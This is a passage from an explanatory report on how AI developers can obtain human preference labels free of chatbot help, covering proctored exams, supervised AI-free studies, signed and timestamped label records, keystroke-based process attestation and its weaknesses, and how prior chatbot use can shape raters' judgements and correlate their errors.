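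LSAC announced in February 2026 that almost all LSAT candidates would have to use a test centre from August. Its remote exams had live proctors, so the decision bears on live remote proctoring as well as automated software. Krinsky (2026), in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, writes for LSAC that remote candidates made up about 40 percent of the total but accounted for most of the score holds LSAC uses to protect the test's integrity. Remote candidates were therefore at least 1.5 times as likely as test-centre candidates to have a score held. But a hold does not prove cheating, and people who planned to cheat may have chosen the remote exam. Krinsky adds that test centres are "not a panacea" and that remote candidates also had more technical problems.

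AI may not have been LSAC's main concern. Its announcements do not mention AI, and an earlier one, *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, blames companies that organise cheating. LSAC offered no in-person exams in mainland China, so suspending the online test stopped all testing there after October 2025.

Neither organisation published figures on how much cheating its proctors missed. Their decisions are still informative because they know more about their own exams than outsiders do and the change inconveniences candidates. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports complaints from ACCA students, including one with a 280-mile round trip. LSAC lets people test remotely if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre, or have a medical need that rules one out. Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, says these remote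 candidates will have live proctors and extra security.

A labelling company that required everyone to work on site, without exceptions, would get labels mostly from people who live near cities and can travel. Adding a few remote raters with live proctors would make the group more representative, provided the company kept their labels separate from those collected on site.

### How labelling differs from an exam

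A single label matters much less to a rater than an exam does to a test taker. A rater who is paid $20 an hour and makes one comparison a minute earns about 33 cents for each, while an exam can decide whether someone gets into law school. Few raters would go to much trouble to cheat on one comparison, but using a chatbot is easy, and it can save them a little effort hundreds of times a week.

If exam scores fall after a proctor is introduced, that is some evidence that people were cheating before. Preferences have no answer key to score against, so a company has to look instead for a change in how often raters agree with a chatbot.

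An exam candidate needs several minutes to copy an essay, but a rater needs only a glance at her phone, so a supervisor has less time to catch her. Suppose the supervisor looks at each of twelve raters for five seconds every minute. A rater who has her phone out for 15 seconds, without checking where the supervisor is looking, has about a one in three chance of being seen. If she does this ten times, the chance of being seen at least once rises to about 98 percent. In practice she would wait for the supervisor to turn away, so keeping phones in lockers probably prevents more AI use than watching does.

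A labelling room may need less protection against stolen questions than an LSAC exam room. LSAC reuses questions, so a leak can spoil a future exam. If a developer uses new comparisons in each session, memorising a few won't help anyone in the next one, though prompts from real users would still be confidential.

### An AI-free group for eight weeks

Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

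The researchers combined device controls with supervised access to a site. The groups worked in separate spaces on laptops and phones supplied for the study. Device and network blocks stopped the internet-only group from opening chatbots or seeing AI summaries in search results. That group also could not use email or messaging apps, and could read online forums but not post questions. Monitoring software recorded which programs people used and for how long.

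At the end, four of the 76 said they had used AI for study help, each in no more than a quarter of their sessions. By their own account, AI use therefore affected at most about 1.3 percent of the group's sessions. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the main sequence of tasks, and excluding those four people did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

Hong's study is the best available example of people working without AI for a long period, but the evidence depends partly on participants' willingness to admit using it. In the 2023 experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, workers who had been told not to use AI admitted far less use than a classifier estimated. Hong's participants had less opportunity to hide AI use during sessions. The researchers told them not to study the tasks at home, but could not control what they did there.

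Participants also had less reason to cheat than many raters. The study paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the protocol, and a chatbot could not do the pipetting for them. A rater with ten minutes per task can have a chatbot do nearly all of it. Paying raters by the hour in a supervised room would reduce their incentive to rush, but not the temptation to avoid a tedious task.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

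METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had more trouble getting people to work without AI. In an experiment that began in August 2025, it paid 57 experienced software developers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. Developers submitted tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks.

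More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among participants who answered a survey, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when METR did not allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

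METR concluded that the experiment gave an unreliable estimate of how much AI speeds up programming, because the people and tasks missing from it were probably those that benefit most from AI. The pay was also lower than the $150 an hour METR had paid in an earlier study, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

A supervised labelling project could likewise lose the raters who depend on AI most. Suppose a third of eligible raters refuse to work without AI, and 70 percent of them prefer the short boiler email, compared with half of the others. Of all eligible raters, 57 percent prefer the short email, but the supervised group would report 50 percent, so the labels would misrepresent what people want even though they were unassisted.

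The problem should be smaller for simple comparisons, where working without AI takes a rater at most a minute longer. It could be serious for experts who review computer code or long legal arguments. METR suggests higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks that people cannot choose. A labelling company could do all of this. It could also ask everyone it invites, including those who decline the supervised work, to rate the same 50 short items, and check whether those who accept and those who decline have different preferences.

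### How being watched can change a rating

Some people dislike being observed. Bergmans and colleagues' review cites an experiment by Karim and colleagues with 295 people, in which 30 percent withdrew from a proctored test and 19 percent from an unproctored one. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) surveyed 237 students who had taken exams through Proctorio and found that students were anxious and feared the software would wrongly flag them.

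That fear has some basis. In the Twente experiment, Proctorio marked honest students as unusual because there was noise outside or they looked away to work on paper. A rater who knows this might stop looking up to think, or hurry through a difficult comparison to look busy.

It is not clear whether proctoring makes people hurry. Students in Alessio's study spent about twice as long on the test when nobody was watching. The researchers attributed this to cheating, since looking things up takes time. In an experiment by Hylton and colleagues, unwatched students took 30 percent longer but scored only 3 percent higher. The researchers thought anxiety might explain the watched students' lower scores. A labelling company therefore shouldn't assume that faster work under supervision is more honest.

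Exam studies provide even less evidence about conformity, because they measure whether answers are correct. Survey researchers generally find that people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer than on a private form. A rater might hesitate to prefer a rude joke, or a blunt reply about religion, if a supervisor could see her screen. She might choose the long, courteous boiler email because it seems more respectable. If the chatbot also overrates courtesy, supervision would make her label less independent of the model, even though it proved that she had no help.

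The risk is lower if the supervisor can see raters' hands but not their answers, as in the protocol above. A remote proctor who watches both the screen and the room would be more intrusive. The company can also tell raters that the supervisor does not assess their opinions, though raters would find this harder to believe if the company attached names or video to individual answers. It can also avoid paying raters more for agreeing with the majority.

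A company could test whether being watched changes raters' choices by putting all its raters in a room without phones and randomly choosing half of them to work with their screens visible to the supervisor. Neither group could easily use AI, so a difference in their ratings would mostly reflect being watched. If 30 percent of raters chose the less polite reply in private and 25 percent chose it when watched, the company would need about 1,250 independent ratings from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

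## Signed records of how a submission was made

Even when a supervisor has watched the work, the labels pass through the vendor's computers before the developer receives them, and somebody could alter, delete or backdate a few on the way. A signed record attached to each label makes such changes detectable. More ambitious designs also record how the rater produced the submission, as evidence that she wrote it herself.

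### A record for one label

Suppose the rater in the boiler example chooses reply B at 10:03. The labelling program creates a record with four parts:

- **A hash** is a short fingerprint of the data. The program puts the prompt, both replies and the choice through a one-way function and gets, say, 5e9a (real fingerprints are much longer). If somebody later changes B to A, the fingerprint no longer matches. But a vendor that changed the label could simply compute a new fingerprint.
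- **A signature** prevents that. The rater's device signs the fingerprint with a private key that the vendor doesn't have, so the vendor cannot sign an altered version. The rater could still sign a new record next week and put today's date on it.
- **A trusted timestamp** prevents backdating. The program sends the fingerprint to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The service receives only the fingerprint, not the label.
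- **A link to the previous record** exposes deletions. Before it computes the fingerprint, the program adds the fingerprint of the rater's previous record to the data. If the vendor deletes comparison 57 because she disagreed with the majority, comparison 58 still refers to it.

The vendor could still remove the last few records of the day, because no later record refers to them. To prevent this, the rater's device can send the latest fingerprint straight to the developer when she finishes.

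### Committing to an answer before seeing the others

When several raters judge the same item, one who can see the others' choices may copy the popular answer, especially if the vendor pays a bonus for agreement. A procedure called commit-then-reveal prevents this:

1. The rater makes her choice. Her program draws a long random number and computes a commitment, which is the hash H(choice, random number, item, pseudonym).
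2. The program publishes the commitment, from which nobody can work out the choice.
3. Once all the raters have published their commitments, their programs reveal the choices and the random numbers.
4. Anyone can now recompute the commitments. If a rater changed her answer after seeing the others, hers will not match.

The random number is necessary because a comparison has only two possible answers. Without it, another rater could compute the hashes for A and B and see which one she had published. The pseudonym stops him from republishing her commitment as his own and copying her answer when she reveals it.

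A platform that people trust can offer the same protection by hiding all answers until everyone has finished. Commitments are useful when people don't trust the platform, perhaps because the vendor earns more when its raters agree. Neither method stops raters from discussing an item beforehand.

Commit-then-reveal also doesn't prevent raters from using chatbots, because a rater can ask one before she commits. If five raters consult the same chatbot, they publish five different commitments and then reveal five identical choices, which look to the developer like independent agreement.

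Commitments can still help a developer who wants each rater to answer alone, then see evidence and revise her answer. If the rater's program sends the commitment for her first answer directly to the developer, and the developer's server releases the evidence only afterwards, the developer knows without relying on the vendor that the answer came before the evidence.

### When a valid signature covers a false statement

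A signature proves that someone with a particular key signed the data, but the data can still be false. If a rater copies a chatbot's choice and ticks a box to say she worked alone, her device signs the false statement and the signature is still valid.

A device can also sign something false because of a fault in its software, as happened with a Nikon camera in 2025. The camera used the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, which attaches a signed history to photographs and other media. Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and verifies a picture's history.

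Nikon (2025) introduced its C2PA service for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, saying it would increase the credibility of images. It suspended the service nine days later, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The photographer Adam Horshack had found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode that let the camera sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got his camera to put a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

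Nikon responded by revoking every certificate it had issued for the service, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports. But the tools people used to check pictures did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted Horshack's images unless he forced them to look. Photographers who had not synchronised their cameras with Nikon's online service could also keep signing new pictures.

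A developer who buys signed labels would need to check for revoked certificates every time it verifies a batch. A flaw in the labelling program could also leave the developer unable to verify months of honest labels. When Nikon had a similar flaw, it told customers that the credentials on their existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance", including those on genuine photographs.

### Recording how a text grows

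Signatures show that someone held a key, timestamps show when something existed, and C2PA tracks a file after its creation. Condrey (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)* that none of these shows how a document was produced. Process attestation is meant to provide signed evidence of how a text developed over time.

David Condrey works for a company called WritersLogic and has written a series of papers and draft standards on the subject. His proposals are for authors, students and journalists, but a rater who writes long critiques or model answers could use the same software. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, describes how it would work:

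1. A program on the writer's computer records the timing of keystrokes and edits. Every 30 seconds it creates a checkpoint.
2. The checkpoint contains a fingerprint of the text so far and the fingerprint of the previous checkpoint. In an earlier design, Condrey (2026), in *Proof of Process (PoP)*, also included the number of characters added and deleted.
3. Between checkpoints, the computer runs a deliberately slow calculation. Each step needs the result of the step before, so nobody can finish sooner by dividing the work among many processors. The result serves as a key that binds the text, timing and typing data together. Anyone who changes one of them later has to redo the calculation from that point.
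4. The program calculates 12 features of the typing, such as how much the gaps between keystrokes vary. Each has to fall within three standard deviations of the average for a large population of typists.
5. The program produces a zero-knowledge proof that all these conditions hold. The verifier learns whether the checkpoint passes, but does not see the keystrokes, the earlier drafts or the exact times.

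The slow calculation makes it hard to invent an hour of writing history in a few seconds. However, a computer can run it unattended, so it is evidence that time passed but not that anyone spent the time writing.

The zero-knowledge proof is included because typing data can reveal a lot about a person. Condrey cites research linking irregular timing to early Parkinson's disease and a study that inferred emotional states from typing with 77 to 88 percent accuracy. Typing patterns can also identify individuals, so they could expose the person behind a rater's pseudonym.

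The reported running costs are low. Proving a one-hour session took 23.4 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip and about 70 seconds on an older Intel machine. A proof takes up 256 bytes, and a verifier can check it in 8.2 milliseconds. In his cost estimates, Condrey counts one such proof for each of the 120 checkpoints in an hour, which comes to about 30 kilobytes and one second of checking. Even so, he estimates that a session costs less than a tenth of a cent.

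### How well the method resists forgery

The system's low cost is of little use if people can fool it. So far Condrey has tested it only in simulations, using existing collections of typing data and forgeries he generated himself. None of the collections includes typing from people known to be using AI. In the version he built, simulated attackers who knew the rules passed almost every session.

He proposes further tests of how the features vary together and over time, and estimates that fewer than one forged session in a trillion would pass them. He gets this figure by multiplying the chance of passing each checkpoint, at most about three in four, across a whole session. This assumes that passing one checkpoint has little effect on the chance of passing the next, but an attacker who finds a way past one may well get past the others in the same way.

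By the same multiplication, the system would reject most honest writers. If each of the 12 features is within the normal range 99.73 percent of the time, and they vary independently, an honest writer passes 96.8 percent of checkpoints but passes all 120 in only about 2 percent of one-hour sessions. The true figure would be higher, because people's typing is fairly consistent from one minute to the next. But a working system would probably have to allow some failed checkpoints, which would also help forgers.

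A zero-knowledge proof has the same limitation as a signature. It proves that the computer held numbers satisfying the rules, but not that the numbers came from someone typing. A rater who controls the software on her computer could supply made-up numbers. A vendor could make that harder by lending her a locked-down laptop and using device attestation to check its software.

Condrey says he has not yet done live validation. He plans to start with at least 200 people writing for 30 minutes or more, then have independent attackers try to defeat the system. He also names results that would count against the system, such as more than 10 percent of genuine checkpoints failing. The independent attacks matter most because he probably has a commercial interest in the outcome, given that WritersLogic published the prototype's code and the company's name appears in the file formats he proposed.

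Condrey's draft standards are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. He submitted them as an individual, and they carry a notice that they should be cited only as work in progress, so they don't amount to outside endorsement. The IETF now lists *Proof of Process (PoP)* as expired and last revised on 18 February 2026. Condrey has continued the project under new names, first Cryptographic Proof of Process and then Cryptographic Proof of Effort.

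The IETF's announcement of his first draft describes the aim as making a record "expensive to fake, not impossible", which is more modest than the one-in-a-trillion estimate. For a rater, "expensive" means that cheating takes extra time.

### Typing a text or composing it

A rater can have a chatbot write her critique and then type it out herself. Condrey concluded in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (January 2026) that typing rhythm can confirm that a person typed a text, but not that the person composed it.

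Two months later, *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) argued that software can distinguish composing from copying if it also considers the words being typed. Someone composing a critique tends to pause before a difficult phrase to decide what to say, while someone copying it from another screen already has the words, so her speed depends mostly on how fast she can type.

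He measures the rank correlation between how complex each part of the text is and how long the writer paused before it. A value of 1 means that the longest pauses always came before the most complex parts, and 0 means no relationship. He reports values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

Those values are promising, but the people composing and the people copying came largely from different studies with different tasks, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with composing. Condrey says a study in which the same people do both is still needed. Even if the reported gap is right, the two groups overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify about 18 percent of each group.

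He also trained a classifier on seven typing features, including an approximation of this correlation, and tested it on essays by 4,971 people. Given one genuine and one forged session, it would rank the genuine one higher 83 percent of the time. The forgeries included pasted text and several kinds of artificial timing. He does not list retyped chatbot answers among them, so the 83 percent is weak evidence of how well the classifier detects retyping, the method a rater is most likely to use.

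The zero-knowledge paper tries another way to detect retyping, by checking for revisions, because people who are copying a text mostly type straight through instead of revising as they would when composing. At Condrey's preferred setting, the test wrongly rejected 4.1 percent of genuine writers and wrongly accepted 6.3 percent of retyped texts. He calibrated it on a collection of academic writing, but he gives the number of writers in that collection as 143 in this paper and 10 in the March paper. If the smaller number is right, the error rates could be quite different for other people. He also acknowledges that the system does not reliably catch writers who mix their own sentences with pasted AI passages.

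The essay writers in the March study were mostly university-educated adults using desktop keyboards. Condrey warns that people writing in a second language may pause over vocabulary even when copying, and that motor impairments can change the timing. People who dictate produce no keystrokes. Many raters work in a second language, so a vendor would have to test the method on its own workforce before using it to dismiss anyone.

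Condrey expects his correlation to work reliably on documents of more than 1,500 words, but a critique in feedback data might have only 60. With 60 words, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.13 in either direction, compared with 0.03 for 1,500 words, so a critique that scores 0.25 could easily be either composed or copied. Condrey concedes that retyping remains worthwhile for short documents, because forgery takes more effort as documents get longer.

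Even a perfect test of whether raters wrote their own text would miss a rater who takes her judgement from a chatbot and explains it in her own words.

Condrey accounts for AI help with tool receipts. An approved AI tool signs a record of each passage it contributes, and the final report gives the share of characters that came from people and from machines. A developer that allows some assistance could use the receipts to see which critiques had help and how much. But the receipts cover only tools that take part. Condrey (2026) states in *CPoE Use Cases* that without receipts, typing signals do not prove that the writer used no undisclosed AI.

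### How little a click records

Process attestation works best on an hour of writing, whereas a preference comparison takes about a minute and ends with one click. With a checkpoint every 30 seconds, the record has two checkpoints, and its only text is the rater's choice, such as "B". It has no gaps between keystrokes, pauses before difficult words or revisions to measure.

The slow calculation is also weaker evidence for a short task. Even a genuine record shows only that a minute passed, and a forged one is harder to detect. To save effort, the verifier tests only two unpredictably chosen steps per checkpoint. If a forger has faked a tenth of the steps, the verifier has a 98.5 percent chance of noticing over 20 checkpoints but only 34 percent over two.

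Tool receipts are also mostly uninformative for comparisons. If a chatbot decides the whole comparison, it contributes a single character, so a record that counts characters would show very little help even though the chatbot supplied all of the judgement.

The labelling program can also record mouse movements, scrolling and how long each reply was on the screen, which helps identify careless work. If the replies total 300 words and the rater chooses after five seconds, she probably didn't read them. But if she photographs the replies with her phone to get help, her log can look like a careful reader's, and signing it doesn't show that she had help.

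### Asking raters for more than a click

A developer could get more evidence from comparisons by requiring written reasons, saving the revision history of those reasons or asking follow-up questions live. The main drawback is the extra time. The table gives illustrative totals for 1,000 one-minute comparisons, based on assumed times of 90 seconds for a 40-word reason, including 30 seconds of thought, and two minutes for a live question.

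| Requirement | Rater time if it applies to every comparison | Rater time if it applies to one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 16 h 40 min | 16 h 40 min |
| Choice and a written reason | 41 h 40 min | 19 h 10 min |
| Choice and a live question | 50 h | 20 h |

Requiring a reason for every comparison would make the work two and a half times as long, but requiring one for a tenth of them would add only 15 percent. The program should pick that tenth at random and ask for the reason after locking the choice. A rater who copied her choice from a chatbot then has to invent a reason or consult the chatbot again. She also can't work honestly on only the comparisons that need a reason, because she doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

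The written reason is weak evidence of who made the choice, because forty words are too few for Condrey's correlation and a chatbot can write a reason as easily as it can choose a reply. Requiring a reason might also change what raters choose, since a rater who expects to explain her choice may prefer the reply that is easier to defend. She might choose the long boiler email over the short one she likes better because "it covers every point politely" is easier to write than "it sounds like a real person". She might do the same if a supervisor could see her screen.

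Saving the revision history takes none of the rater's time, but it requires collecting sensitive data about her typing. It is most useful for long critiques and model answers. An honest rater who writes "B is shorter and gives a deadline" has little to revise, so she could look as if she were copying.

Live questions are harder to prepare for. Condrey suggests an oral defence as an alternative for students who do not want software monitoring their typing. On a labelling project, an interviewer could call the rater just after she locks her choice and ask which sentence decided it, or whether she would still prefer B if it did not mention the baby. A rater who had not read the replies would struggle to answer.

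A rater who had read the responses but taken a chatbot's advice might still explain the choice well. People can explain choices they did not make. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Most people did not notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

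Live questions also need an interviewer, which takes another 3 hours 20 minutes of work when one comparison in ten gets a question. A remote rater could still read a chatbot's suggestions from a phone during the call. A supervised room without phones would prevent this, but the room already provides most of the protection by itself.

For plain comparisons, signed records are more useful for protecting evidence the developer collects in other ways. The record for one label can include the rater's pseudonym, the result of the laptop's software check and a fingerprint of the supervisor's incident log. If the log reports a phone, the developer can confirm that the vendor has not removed or altered any of the affected labels. Process attestation suits model answers and long critiques better, but a developer should first test it on raters who have agreed to retype chatbot answers.

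## AI influence that reaches raters before the session

Supervised rooms, locked laptops and signed records all concern what happens while a rater is working. A developer who combined them perfectly could be sure that no AI system helped with a label. To treat that label as an independent check on a model, the developer would still need an argument like this one:

1. The session was sealed, so no AI helped.
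2. No AI helped, so the judgement was the rater's own.
3. The judgement was the rater's own, so it is independent of the model.

Suppose the rater in the boiler example had trouble with her own landlord last night and asked a chatbot which kind of email works best. It recommended several courteous paragraphs under headings, and its reasons convinced her. This morning she leaves her phone in a locker, reads the two replies in a supervised room and picks the five courteous paragraphs.

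No AI helped the rater during the session, so a certificate of unassisted work would be true. The choice is also her own in the ordinary sense, because she read both replies and would defend her pick. But if the model in training overrates long, polite emails, as the chatbot she used the night before did, her label repeats the model's error, and the third step of the argument fails.

The argument has a gap because "own" changes meaning between the second and third steps. In the second, it means only that nobody supplied the answer during the session. In the third, it must mean that whatever shaped the rater's judgement had no part in the model's errors. Holding the session in a sealed room cannot establish this, and few people who use the internet would meet the third step's standard.

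A vendor can mostly prevent raters from asking an AI about specific items before a session by using new items and assigning them at random. A rater may still have asked about something similar. AI may also have shifted her opinions, vocabulary or taste, or helped write the guidelines she works from.

### Remembered answers

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the sealed room. In it, 199 people diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells. The instructions said which colour had to be in the majority for a positive result. For the first 60 images, half the participants also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The recommendations were always wrong for images with 40 percent dark cells and correct for all others. Everyone then classified 25 more images without help.

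While the recommendations were visible, the assisted group misclassified 35 percent of the images the AI got wrong, compared with 6 percent for people working alone. After the recommendations stopped, the assisted group still misclassified 18 percent, compared with 5 percent. Both groups made almost no errors on most other images, so the assisted group had picked up the AI's particular mistake rather than simply becoming careless.

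The last 25 images included five with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a type the AI had never given advice on. People who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these five in line with its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. Using new items therefore gives only partial protection against earlier AI influence.

In a further experiment with 197 people, those who had just worked with the AI still misclassified 33 percent of the critical images when working without it, compared with 7 percent for people who had not yet seen its advice. About four in five participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

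These experiments measured judgements with clear right answers that participants could see for themselves. But the unassisted phase came in the same session, not a day later, and the task was new to all the participants. A rater with years of experience would probably rely less on what a chatbot had told her.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study in which people were better at telling true information from false while a chatbot helped them, but became less accurate on new items without its help. This is evidence that their unaided judgement got worse, but not that their errors matched the chatbot's.

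### Opinions after using AI

AI can also change opinions on questions with no answer key. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to argue either for or against social media. Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant.

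In the survey, 45 percent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. The opinions expressed in the posts shifted more, by about 0.5, partly because some people accepted suggestions to save time. Judging by the posts alone would therefore overestimate how much people changed their minds.

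Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, later worked on a similar study covering issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions, including some who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. The study's preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing influenced them more than the same suggestions shown as static text.

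Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing task. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, waited two weeks. They had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

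The persuading chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who returned after 14 to 16 days, ratings it had tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings it had tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but only 26 people had any ratings low enough for this. Ratings in the neutral conversations barely changed.

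The ratings might have shifted without the chatbot's influence, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot pushed in that direction too. The average for the neutral conversations would not reveal this if it mixed high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but a larger study that randomly chose which way the chatbot pushed would be more convincing.

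Even people who never open a chatbot see AI text in search results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on publicly debated issues. Those whose page included an AI summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than did those whose page had none.

These experiments all measured judgements about social and moral issues, so they are most relevant to raters who compare replies on contested topics. In the writing and conversation experiments, the researchers also told the AI which side to take. An ordinary chatbot would favour one side less consistently, but many raters will have used one for months rather than a few minutes. The effect sizes therefore can't be applied directly to feedback data.

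### Words, ideas and taste

There is better evidence that AI changes how people speak than that it changes what they prefer. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 machine-learning papers and 1,000 conference talks and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more frequent in both abstracts and talks. But speakers often prepare their talks in writing, perhaps with a chatbot, so the finding may not reflect a change in how they speak unprepared.

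Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied unscripted podcasts. They used the earlier history of other words to estimate how often speakers would have said the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often if ChatGPT had not been released. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15 percent below, as newer models appeared and people came to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their estimates.

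The revised paper also includes an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner. The partner consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the AI's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the AI's word 63 percent of the time.

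These results concern wording, and a rater who has started saying "delve" may still prefer the same responses as before. Absorbed vocabulary matters more in written critiques, where a reviewer looking for AI-style words could accuse a rater of using AI when she wrote every sentence herself.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured similarity in ideas instead of wording. They had 61 students do creative tasks for a week, with half using ChatGPT on five of the days. A month later, all of them listed uses for a sponge without help. The ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others, where 1 means identical. The sample is small, and inventing uses for a sponge is a different skill from judging somebody else's text.

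A preference comparison depends on taste, such as whether a rater likes headings and courteous openings. People often come to like what they see repeatedly, so months of reading chatbot replies could plausibly give raters a taste for their style. Of these results, the forced choice between two synonyms comes closest to such an effect, but choosing between two words is very different from choosing between two emails.

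### Guidelines drafted with a chatbot

AI can also influence every rater on a project through the project's guidelines. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to draft the rubric, the list of qualities that raters should reward, and the chatbot suggests completeness, clear structure and a courteous tone. Raters who follow the rubric will choose a five-paragraph email over a shorter one, even if they have never used a chatbot, and the most conscientious raters will do so most consistently.

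AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, provide some indirect evidence. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 of them on three collections of graded answers. The average correlation between judges was 0.49 on two collections with human labels and 0.71 on one that GPT-4 had labelled. The paper's explanation is that the judges had learned from similar rubrics. But the collections also differ in other ways, and people might follow a rubric less closely than models do.

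The developer has complete control over the rubric, so AI influence through it is the easiest kind to deal with. The developer can have people write the rubric, or randomly give half the raters a human-written version and half an AI-drafted one. If raters with the AI-drafted version agree with the chatbot more often, the rubric is the likely cause.

### How many independent raters a panel contains

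Raters who have absorbed the same influences tend to make the same mistakes, and a panel of them contains less information than its size suggests. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective number of raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two raters' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each rater's error has variance v, the average of n independent raters has variance v / n. Correlated errors multiply that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r. The effective number is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise.

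Ten raters with a correlation of r = 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent raters. Recruiting more people helps very little, because a hundred raters with the same correlation count as about 3.3, and no number of raters can count as more than 1 / r. A developer who treats the ten as independent will report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

A personhood credential stops one person from posing as ten raters, but ten different people whose errors correlate at 0.3 can all hold valid credentials.

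Agreement can be misleading, as a study of AI judges shows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

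Using more varied models helped little. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. The result was similar when the nine models compared pairs of chatbot replies, with the nine equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6.

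Human errors were less correlated. On Kohli's main dataset and two similar ones, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. These figures are approximate because Kohli sampled from each item's pooled labels and did not follow individual people. The labels date from 2020 or earlier, so people's errors were already correlated before ChatGPT existed, partly because some items mislead almost everybody.

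If chatbots raised the correlation among human raters to the level Kohli found among models, ten people would also count as only 2.2 independent raters. Each could still be correctly certified as unassisted. If all ten agreed, their verdict would look like stronger evidence than it was, particularly to a developer who had paid extra to verify them.

### When raters share the model's errors

The effective number measures how much raters' errors overlap with one another, but not whether they overlap with the model's errors. The second kind of overlap does more damage. Raters from one city might all misread the same foreign idiom, but if the model understands it, their shared error won't hide any of the model's mistakes.

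Raters who picked up a model's errors before the session inflate the model's score. Like a rater who copies some of her labels, they can also miss more of the model's mistakes without becoming less accurate overall.

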